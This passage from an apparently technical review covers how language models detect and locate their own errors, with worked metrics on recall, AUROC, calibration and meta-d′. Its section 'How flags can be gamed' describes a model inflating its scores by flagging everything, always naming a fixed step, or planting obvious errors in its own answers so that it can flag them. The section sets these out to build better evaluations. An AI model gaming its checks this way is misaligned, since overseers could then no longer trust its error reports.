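Some of this difference probably comes from how the models had to report an error's location, rather than from how well they found the error. A model can identify a separate thought by its number, but to mark a place in continuous text it has to copy a passage exactly, and the software couldn't find quotations with small changes in wording or punctuation. Only 33.5% of the cases with continuous text had a usable position from both the model and the reference. Even the three reference models gave positions within 10% of the solution's length of each other in only 58% of the cases where all three gave valid quotations. The result is good evidence that separate thoughts make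 it easier to report where an error is, but weaker evidence that they make it easier to recognise one.

Finding the right place helped with correction. A model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer from a clean prefix as from one that still contained the error. The difference was only about five percentage points per attempt, however, and most attempts failed either way. When the model made repeated attempts until its answer matched the answer key, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points. Part of that gain could come from elimination. The smallest model went from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where repeated feedback that an answer is wrong will eventually rule out all the wrong options.

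Without the answer key, the models had to judge whether their own answers were wrong. This task, which is detection rather than localization, turned out to be the weak point. The researchers tried a single check, then nine checks with three rules for combining them. In the table, recall is the share of wrong answers that the model sent back for correction, and specificity is the share of right answers that it left alone. The last two columns give the share of initially right answers that the process made wrong and the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected.

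| Rule for calling an answer wrong | Recall | Specificity | Spoiled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Majority of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The loosest rule catches almost every wrong answer, but it also flags more than two thirds of the right ones. The strictest rule flags few right answers but misses most of the wrong ones. Taking a majority improves both numbers by only two or three points.

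Nine checks add so little because they are far from independent. If they were independent, a right answer would pass all nine with probability 0.669⁹, which is under 3%, but 31% of right answers passed. A model that misjudges an answer once apparently tends to misjudge it again, though differences in how easy the answers are to judge could also contribute. According to the lay summary of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, localization improved with model size, but this kind of self-checking did not.

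Combining flags on individual steps also involves a trade-off between precision and recall. When Wang and colleagues had panels of models check the Olympiad solutions and kept only the flags that a majority agreed on, precision was 86% to 93%, but recall fell to between 38% and 63%. Keeping every flag that any panel member raised gave a much higher balanced F1, because different checks had found different errors. Even three runs of the same model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 82.3 after a debate over their findings, 13 points above the best single run. Extra checks seem to help more with finding errors across many steps than with giving a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer.

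### How flags can be gamed

Some flagging habits score well even when the model makes no judgement about the content. A model may learn such a habit by accident, or because its training rewards flags that match errors.

Flagging every answer as wrong gives perfect recall, and on a test where most answers are wrong it can also give a high F1. In most BIG-Bench Mistake tasks, 85% of the answers were wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculated that flagging every answer would get an F1 of 78, after weighting the scores for right and wrong answers by how common they were. GPT-4, judging step by step, got between 76 and 86 depending on the task, so on some tasks it did no better than flagging every answer without reading it.

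The remedy is to include faultless work and report specificity beside recall. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran a panel on 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The panel flagged at least one error in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong final answers, a recall of 96.9%. But it also flagged 505 of the 1,536 solutions with right answers, or 33%. Some of those surely contained a bad step, so 33% isn't a false-alarm rate, but it does make the recall less impressive.

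If any overlap counts as a hit, a model can flag the whole Einstein answer as one long passage and get credit for finding both errors. Scoring by words removes this advantage, because precision then falls to the fraction of words that are wrong, about 5%. Vague comments are harder to score. "Some of the dates and places may be inaccurate" is true of many biographies, but a lenient grader might count it as finding the error about Vienna.

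Wang and colleagues told the models on their panel to check whether each comment could apply unchanged to a different problem, and to rewrite it if so. The models also rated how specific each comment was, from 1 to 5, and kept only those rated 4 or higher. Because the models applied these rules to their own comments and the scoring ignored the comments' text, the balanced F1 scores don't show whether the rules worked.

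A better check is whether a flag helps someone fix the error. In the AIME experiment, the model that had written the solutions retried the 877 that were flagged. It got 71.2% right when it saw only the flagged locations, and 76.2% when it also saw what the panel thought was wrong and how serious it was. The comments evidently helped, and a vague warning would presumably have helped much less.

Errors aren't spread evenly, so a program can find some of them just by guessing where they usually occur. In ProcessBench, many errors fall within the first few steps. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026), a collection of AI agents' attempts at scientific tasks, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step, so a program that always named that step would find the first error in that share of the faulty attempts.

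Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents handling customer requests for an airline and a shop. Always naming the last step as the error was right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because of a labeling convention. In most failures, no single step had made success impossible and the agent gave up, so the label went to the point where it gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that could be confirmed by replaying the run, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

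As a remedy, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the score of the best rule that ignores the content:

gain = accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best position rule

The candidate rules always name the first, the middle or the last step. To avoid picking a rule that wins by luck, the best one is chosen on half the runs and scored on the other half, over many random splits. The model's gain is its accuracy minus that rule's score, so a model with 70% accuracy gains only 3 points if the rule gets 67%. After this correction, the tested methods gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, while several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

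Subtracting a baseline can also make a result look better. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, the best model without a reference solution found 54.9% of first errors in grade-school problems and 42.5% in harder ones. That looks like a large drop. But the harder solutions had more steps, so naming a random step was right only 9.5% of the time, against 18.3% on the easier ones. The gain over guessing was 37 points on the easier problems and 33 on the harder ones. (A random step is a weaker opponent than the best position rule, so both gains may be somewhat flattering.)

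A model can game the clean-prefix measure by always naming step 1 as the error. Deleting everything from step 1 onwards leaves an empty prefix, which contains no errors. The model would therefore have 100% clean prefixes, better than any model in the Thought-ICS study.

Samanta and colleagues address this by looking at the distribution of deviations, meaning the step the model named minus the reference step. Suppose the first errors in four solutions are at steps 2, 4, 6 and 9. Always naming step 1 gives deviations of −1, −3, −5 and −8. A model that names steps 2, 4, 5 and 10 has deviations of 0, 0, −1 and +1. Its last prefix isn't clean, because it includes the error at step 9, so the model scores only 75%, but it locates the errors much more accurately than always naming step 1 does. The larger models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* mostly named a step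 at or near the first error, so their deviations clustered around zero.

This rules out a habit of naming step 1 in the larger models. It is weaker evidence against subtler guessing, because errors in these solutions were concentrated in the first half, and a model that always named a typical early step would also get many deviations near zero. The wrong solutions averaged 12.6 steps, though, so a fixed guess still had a fair amount of room to miss. Comparing the models with the best position rule would settle whether they were guessing this way.

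**Planting easy errors.** The habits so far involve only the flags, but a model that also writes the answer can add errors that are easy to flag. Suppose a long report contains 10 real errors, and the model flags three of them and raises three false alarms. It then adds 10 obvious mistakes, such as misspelled names or impossible dates, and flags them all.

| | Honest report | With 10 planted errors |
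|---|---|---|
| Errors in the text | 10 | 20 |
| Flags | 6 | 16 |
| Flags on errors | 3 | 13 |
| Precision | 3/6 = 50% | 13/16 = 81% |
| Recall | 3/10 = 30% | 13/20 = 65% |
| F1 | 38% | 72% |
| Errors without a flag | 7 | 7 |

The report has become worse, but the scores have nearly doubled. Specificity would barely change, since the three false alarms remain and the number of correct parts is almost the same. Only the last row shows that the reader is no better off, because the same seven errors are still unflagged.

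One remedy is therefore to report the number of unflagged errors per answer alongside precision and recall. Another is to have the model finish its answer before asking it for flags. This removes the incentive to plant errors, unless training has taught the model to expect the request. Researchers can also compare the total number of errors with the number in answers the model writes when no flags are requested. A rise from 10 to 20 with flags would show that the model was planting errors.

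An experimenter with no bad incentive can inflate precision and recall in the same way by adding easy injected errors to a set of natural ones, perhaps just to have more errors. Scoring the natural errors separately would bring recall back down to 30%.

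## Token confidence and the AUROC

Token confidence comes in degrees, unlike a flag, which is either present or absent. Researchers can check whether the wrong parts of an answer tend to have lower confidence than the right ones. They can do this without asking the model anything, but they need its probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open models.

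### From probabilities to a score

Take the invented probabilities for claim 5 of the Einstein answer again (Vienna 0.34, Prague 0.31, Zurich 0.12), and suppose that Berlin had 0.13 and Bern 0.10. For claim 8, suppose that the wording about relativity is a single token with a probability of 0.9 and that one alternative had the other 0.1. Three common scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

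| Score | Calculation | Claim 5 | Claim 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log of the probability of the token written | −1.08 | −0.11 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p over all possible tokens | 1.48 | 0.33 |
| Margin | highest probability − second highest | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Log-probability depends on the token the model wrote (its negative is called surprisal). Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability, whichever token it wrote. The two usually agree, but if the model had given Prague a probability of 0.9 and a random draw had picked Vienna at 0.05, the surprisal would be high and the entropy low, so entropy would miss the error. The margin uses only the probabilities of the top two tokens. Here all three scores indicate doubt about claim 5 and little doubt about claim 8.

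To score a whole claim, researchers have to combine its tokens. Suppose the probabilities in claim 5 were these:

In (0.8) 1911 (0.6) he (0.9) became (0.2) a (0.9) full (0.5) professor (0.95) in (0.8) Vienna (0.34)

The product of the token probabilities is 0.01, the model's probability for the exact sentence. This product shrinks as text gets longer, so researchers often use the mean log-probability instead. Here it is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.60. But a single low-probability token has a limited effect on the mean. If Vienna had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.34, the typical probability would rise only to 0.67.

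The alternative is to take the worst token, meaning the minimum probability or the maximum surprisal or entropy. *TRACE* (2026) reports that among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharper local spikes were wrong more often. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a classifier that combined learned features of each token did better with the maximum than with the mean in all twelve pairings of model and dataset, though the average gain was only about 0.02 in AUROC. The minimum can also mislead, as in claim 5, where the lowest probability belongs to "became" rather than to Vienna.

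### Many good wordings

The word "became" is correct but got only 0.2, because the model could equally well have written "was appointed" or "took up a post as". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists the tokens that most often had low probability in models' reasoning. Some expressed doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", but others were interchangeable words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just".

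Confidence also varies with the kind of token. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured it in five open models working on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The typical probability of a model's top choice was about 0.77 where it wrote ordinary words and 0.98 where it wrote digits. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and the later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split also scored higher than ordinary words. In Maria's age problem, the model would probably be very confident wherever it copied the son's wrong age, because it had already committed to that number.

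One remedy, called claim-conditioned probability, counts an alternative token against the model's choice only if it would change the meaning of the claim. "Prague" would count against "Vienna", but "was appointed" wouldn't count against "became". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. Claim-conditioned probability was one of the two that best combined a high average result with consistency, but no score was reliable on every task and model.

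### AUROC as a ranking probability

Turning confidence into flags requires choosing a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice by summarizing performance across all thresholds. Suppose the ten Einstein claims have the error scores below, where each score is 1 minus the probability of the claim's least likely factual word.

| Claim | Error score | Actually wrong? |
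|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | 0.30 | no |
| 1 | 0.20 | no |
| 9 | 0.15 | no |
| 8 | 0.10 | yes |
| 10 | 0.08 | no |
| 2 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.02 | no |

Start with a threshold so high that it flags nothing, then lower it past one claim at a time. On a graph, plot recall upwards and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct claims with a flag) to the right. Passing claim 5 takes recall from 0 to 50%. The next four claims are correct, and each moves the curve one eighth of the way to the right at a height of 50%. Claim 8 lifts recall to 100%, and the last four claims each add another eighth at full height. The area under the curve is therefore

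4 × 1/8 × 0.5 + 4 × 1/8 × 1 = 0.75

Each correct claim adds a strip to this area, and the height of the strip is the share of errors that score higher than that claim. Averaging the heights over all the correct claims gives the chance that a randomly chosen error outscores a randomly chosen correct claim:

AUROC = P(error scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair an error with a correct claim. Claim 5 outscores all eight correct claims and claim 8 outscores four, so the AUROC is 12/16.

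AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they can be probabilities, logarithms or something else. A score that ranks claims at random gets 0.5 on average whatever the base rate, which is an advantage over F1. But when either errors or correct answers are scarce, the AUROC estimate is very uncertain. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models each answered 200 trivia questions and got only 12 and 5 right. The margin score had an AUROC of 0.718 on one model and 0.887 on the other. The study's 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, too wide to establish which of its four detectors was best on either model.

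### Confidence in short factual answers

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a particularly cheap score. They looked only at the first meaningful token of an answer, took the 100 most probable candidates for it, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They then computed

first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / log 100

The score is 1 if a single candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If the question were where Einstein became a full professor in 1911, and the answer started with the city, the five probabilities above would give a score of 1 − 1.48/4.61 = 0.68.

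Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. Another model graded the answers. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten further answers | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence needs only one answer, whereas measuring agreement needs eleven answers and a second model to compare their meanings. First-token confidence's lead over agreement was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, so Gabriel and Wang describe it as matching agreement rather than beating it. Stated confidence did much worse on average, but with Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA it scored 0.774, about the same as first-token confidence at 0.772.

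This is good evidence that token confidence helps detect wrong short answers. Gabriel and Wang don't expect it to catch errors the model makes with high confidence, and they don't claim that it works for long answers. Each answer was a single item, so every comparison used to calculate the AUROC of 0.820 was between answers to different questions. A score that measured only how hard each question was for the model could do very well on such a test.

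### Pooling different responses

Researchers can compare parts of the same long response, but many studies pool the parts from all responses into one list before computing the AUROC. Pooling can produce an excellent AUROC even when token confidence does not help locate the mistakes within a response.

Suppose a model writes two responses with ten claims each. Response A has one wrong claim and response B has nine. The model assigns one confidence score to every claim in A and a lower one to every claim in B. Together the responses contain ten errors and ten correct claims, which make 100 pairs of one error and one correct claim.

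| Error from | Correct claim from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 81 | error scores higher | 81 |
| A | A | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| A | B | 1 | error scores lower | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the scores don't help identify the wrong claim in A or the right claim in B. Within-response AUROC compares only parts of the same response and then averages over responses. Here it is 0.5 for both A and B, the same as guessing.

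Zhou and colleagues use the same numbers in an example with two questions and ten responses to each. They also split the pooled figure into its two sources:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N_same is the number of pairs from the same question, and A_same is the AUROC among those pairs. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. As a test covers more questions, pairs from different questions soon far outnumber pairs from the same question. In the experiments, they made up 99% of all pairs on average, so the pooled AUROC gave almost no information about the other 1%.

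| Score, averaged over the whole response | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the 1st and 20th most probable tokens (in log-probability) | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The items here are whole responses, so the experiment shows that confidence is poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question. It doesn't directly test whether confidence can locate errors within a response. Part of the contrast also comes from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which are easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues separately measured how often the question with the higher accuracy also had the higher average confidence. For the gap score, this rate was 0.740 on all questions but 0.666 on those with both right and wrong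 responses. The corresponding within-question AUROC, giving each question equal weight, was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 could be chance.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined individual tokens within responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which models answered from supplied documents and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a marked passage but barely above 0.5 for the later tokens, presumably because the rest of a false statement is easy to predict once the model has begun it. The averages within responses showed the same pattern, but the result for the first token varied greatly between responses.

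Even the 0.8 may be somewhat too high, because a marked passage normally begins at the start of a word, and Zhou and colleagues found that models are less certain there than in the middle of a word. Comparing first tokens only with correct tokens that also start a word would remove this advantage. Recent results for all wrong tokens together are much weaker. Figures in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) imply that entropy had an AUROC of no more than about 0.64 on one model and 0.55 on another, Gemma 4 26B.

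Within-response AUROC is undefined for a response with no errors or only errors, so researchers have to exclude those responses. When a response has only one error, its AUROC is very noisy. A high value also doesn't establish self-knowledge, since the claims in a single response can differ in how difficult they appear.

### From a ranking to useful flags

AUROC doesn't measure what share of flags will be right, because that depends on the base rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a threshold flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. That makes 35 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so about 27% of the flags are right.

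| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Actually right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are correct, a precision of about 27%. The signal's AUROC would still be about 0.90, which is usually considered excellent, if the scores of the wrong and right claims followed two bell curves of equal width. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 64% if a fifth of the claims were wrong and 87.5% if half were. A detector that does well on a test with many errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a model that makes few.

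Some researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Agnimo and colleagues note that a score that is the same for every claim has an area equal to the base rate, so the baseline here would be 0.05.

A reader with little time may check only the token with the lowest confidence. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether that token was the wrong one. Diffusion language models start from text with hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. They can also give a probability for a token that is already there, using the text on both sides of it. Zhang and colleagues took correct programs and replaced one token with another of the same kind, such as == with !=. They kept a program only if it then failed its tests, which confirmed that the replacement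 had introduced an error.

The confidence gap is the average confidence in the correct tokens minus the average confidence in the wrong ones. The top-1 hit rate is the share of programs in which the wrong token had the lowest confidence, and the top-5 hit rate is the share in which it had one of the five lowest.

| Model | Confidence gap | Top-1 hit rate | Top-5 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 0.094 | 0.590 |
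| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.770 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.509 |

Dream-7B had by far the largest gap and the worst top-1 hit rate. A hypothetical program shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 50 correct tokens and one wrong one, and the model's confidence is 0.95 in 47 of the correct tokens, 0.05 in the other three, and 0.30 in the wrong one. The gap is then about 0.60, and the within-response AUROC is also high, at 0.94, because the model is less confident in the wrong token than in 47 of the 50 correct ones. But the three least confident tokens are all correct, so someone who checks tokens from least to most confident would reach the error only on the fourth.

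Training can widen the gap without improving the ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B more of its ordinary training, on code. On one set of programs, the gap grew from 0.265 to 0.402 while the top-1 hit rate fell from 0.165 to 0.152, although the hit rate rose over the four sets together. Training that included deliberately corrupted tokens raised the hit rate on the first set to 0.608. Part of that gain depended on the kind of error. A smaller model trained this way kept only about half of its top-1 advantage over ordinary training when the injected tokens were plausible under the original model.

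Dream-7B nonetheless repaired 78% of the programs with one error in a single round, more than either of the other models. The procedure rewrote every token with a confidence of 0.9 or less, so the wrong token only had to be among them. After four rounds the figure had dropped to 73% because the model had also overwritten correct tokens.

### How AUROC can mislead

Longer responses have more room for errors, so length alone can predict which responses contain one. In the RAGTruth test by Agnimo and colleagues, 27% of Llama 2 13B's shortest responses contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% of its longest. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but 0.54 to 0.57 among responses of similar length. Within these groups of similar length, the probability of the whole response, which falls as the response grows, did no better than chance on the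 two Llama models but remained useful on Mistral 7B.

Answer length can also distort the marking. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, examined automatic marking by word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right. A confidence score that also penalizes length will be low for these answers, which raises its AUROC. Santilli and colleagues proved that random marking mistakes unrelated to the score can only pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas a bias shared by the marking and the score can push it up or down. Answer length by itself was competitive with real uncertainty scores under word-overlap marking, but came last when a language model did the marking.

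Researchers can also choose among many scores and many ways to combine tokens. On the same responses by Qwen3 8B, Zhou and colleagues got a within-question AUROC of 0.674 from the gap score and 0.493 from the log-probability of the top token. The result also depends on which part of the response is scored. Confidence early in a response indicated how hard the question was but hardly separated right responses from wrong ones. Confidence in the final answer separated them slightly better than average confidence over the whole response did. Someone who tries dozens of combinations and reports the best will probably overstate how well it works. The best choice for one task is also a poor guide to the best choice for another. Agnimo and colleagues found almost no agreement between the rankings of their 46 scores on different tasks. Researchers can address both problems by choosing the score on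 separate data from the same task and then testing it once.

Adding trivially correct text raises the AUROC even when the errors are judged no better. Suppose the Einstein answer had ten more claims such as "Einstein was a person", all with error scores below 0.02. Both errors would outscore all ten, so the count would rise from 12 of 16 pairs to 32 of 36, and the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89. With 100 such claims it would be 0.98. Claim 8 would still rank below the same four correct claims. Token-level tests include a lot of this padding by default, because they score punctuation and the ends of words. Obeso and colleagues remove much of it by scoring only entities, both for their probes and for the confidence scores used as a comparison.

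Mixing easy and hard questions has a similar effect. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. On the hard questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5. Adding an equal number of easy questions raises the AUROC to 0.95.

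Real token scores vary with difficulty. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, computed surprisal and entropy over the sentences that models had to interpret, many of which contained idioms or metaphors. These scores helped predict, before a model answered, which sentences it would get wrong. Computing AUROC within responses, or within groups of equally hard questions, reduces the influence of difficulty. AUROC can also vary with the model's ability at the task, which needs a separate correction.

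### Ranking and calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the claims with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the claims into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences:

ECE = Σ (share of claims in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

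An ECE of zero is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is also better. The table compares two invented sets of confidence levels for the Einstein answer, in which eight of the ten claims are right. The ECE uses bins ten percentage points wide.

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
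|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every claim | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 99% in the right claims, 95% in the wrong ones | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A constant score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. The other set of scores perfectly separates both errors from the correct claims, but it is badly overconfident and does worse on both calibration measures. It is easier to repair, though, because a researcher with some labelled answers could learn to read 95% as "probably wrong", whereas any rescaling of the constant score would still give every claim the same number.

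A model can even be perfectly calibrated and have a high AUROC without localizing its mistakes. In the pooling example, suppose confidence is 90% throughout response A, where nine of the ten claims are right, and 10% throughout response B, where one of the ten is right. The ECE is zero and the pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each response, right and wrong claims get the same confidence.

In real models too, a score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a score based on the probability of the answer had an AUROC of about 0.85 at the start of a conversation but an ECE of 0.23.

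Taubenfeld and colleagues found the opposite. They had nine models write 30 responses to each of thousands of questions, then compared several kinds of confidence after rescaling them to improve calibration. The best calibrated was the model's verdict of 0 or 1 on its own response, with an ECE of 0.005. But given a right and a wrong response to the same question, the verdict favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The probability the model gave to the verdict "1" had a higher ECE, 0.030, but favoured the right response 62.3% of the time. The researchers then used each kind of confidence to weight a vote among ten responses. An unweighted vote needed about 11 responses to match the accuracy of the vote weighted by the verdict, and nearly 19 to match the vote weighted by the probability.

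## Separating self-monitoring from skill at the task

Skill at a task affects which mistakes a model makes, and some mistakes are easier to notice than others. So if one model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, and another's does so with 0.66, the first model may be better at the task rather than better at monitoring itself.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the extreme case in people, which is guessing. Someone who guesses between two options is right only by luck and has no evidence that could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so their AUROC will be about 0.5 however good they are at judging themselves. A skilled person mostly makes mistakes on borderline cases, where they are naturally less confident.

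AUROC can also rise while a model's accuracy falls. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small open models answer factual questions at higher temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random. Accuracy fell, but the AUROC of token confidence rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had lost no knowledge. The extra errors may have come from sampling improbable tokens, which are easy to detect from token confidence. The effect may not be general, though. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli corrected a bias in the automatic marking and found that confidence became much more informative at higher temperatures in only one of four models.

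### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from self-monitoring. They assume that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, which can be pictured as a number. If the task is to spot false claims, the numbers for true claims form one bell curve, and those for false claims form another of the same width, centred on a higher number. The judge says "false" whenever the number is above a threshold, called the criterion (c). Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

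d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Calling a claim false counts as flagging it, so the hit rate equals recall. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose two models each judge 100 false and 100 true claims about Einstein. The first calls 84 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones false, so its d′ is 2.0 and its criterion is 0. The second calls 69 of the false claims and 7 of the true ones false, so its d′ is also 2.0, but its criterion is 0.5. The models are equally good at telling true from false, but the second needs more evidence before it calls a claim false.

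Type 1 judgements are about the world, while type 2 judgements are about the model's own answers, such as how likely its verdict on a claim is to be right. Finding the mistake in another model's solution, as in ProcessBench, is therefore a type 1 task. An AUROC for how well a model detects its own errors is a type 2 score.

An ideal judge would base both judgements on the same evidence and be more confident the further that evidence lay from the criterion. The best possible type 2 AUROC then follows from d′. The table assumes equal numbers of true and false claims, a criterion midway between the curves, and confidence ratings on a continuous scale.

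| d′ | Verdicts that are right | AUROC of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The two models at the start of this section, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.66, could both be monitoring themselves perfectly.

### Meta-d′ and its ratio

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need in order to produce the confidence ratings a model actually gave. To estimate it, researchers count how often the model used each confidence level when it was right and when it was wrong. They then search for the ideal judge whose ratings would best match those counts, keeping its criterion in the same proportion to its sensitivity as the model's own. Dividing by the model's real d′ gives a measure of efficiency:

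ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the verdicts. According to Fleming and Lau, a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost.

A well-informed model might have a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80, and a poorly informed one a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66. Under the table's assumptions, the AUROC determines meta-d′.

| Model | d′ | AUROC | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
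|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Poorly informed | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1.00 |

The well-informed model's confidence is the better guide to which answers to check, which is all that many users need. But this advantage comes from the model's skill at the task. It uses the information it has less effectively than the other model does when judging its own answers.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found a real pair like this. They had three models judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

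| Model | Task | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
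| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. On the missing "the", DeepSeek's AUROC dropped sharply but its ratio barely changed, so its main problem there was with the task itself rather than with self-monitoring. Mistral's ratio, however, fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

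The low AUROCs probably reflect coarse confidence ratings as well as skill at the task. Outside the first task, the models used less of the confidence scale, and Mistral used essentially two of the five levels. Right and wrong answers therefore often got the same rating, and these ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. With finer ratings, an ideal judge with Mistral's meta-d′ of 1.77 would have an AUROC of about 0.77 instead of 0.67.

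### What the ratio fails to remove

The ratio removes most, but not all, of the influence of skill. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on data from people doing visual and similar perceptual tasks. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, AUROC rose by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, while the ratio fell by about 0.2. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also concludes that the ratio still depends on skill, though perhaps little enough to be acceptable. Because the ratio divides by d′, it also becomes unstable when d′ is small, so Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1.

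General overconfidence also affects the ratio. When Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make them higher overall, the ratio rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, although nobody's self-monitoring had changed.

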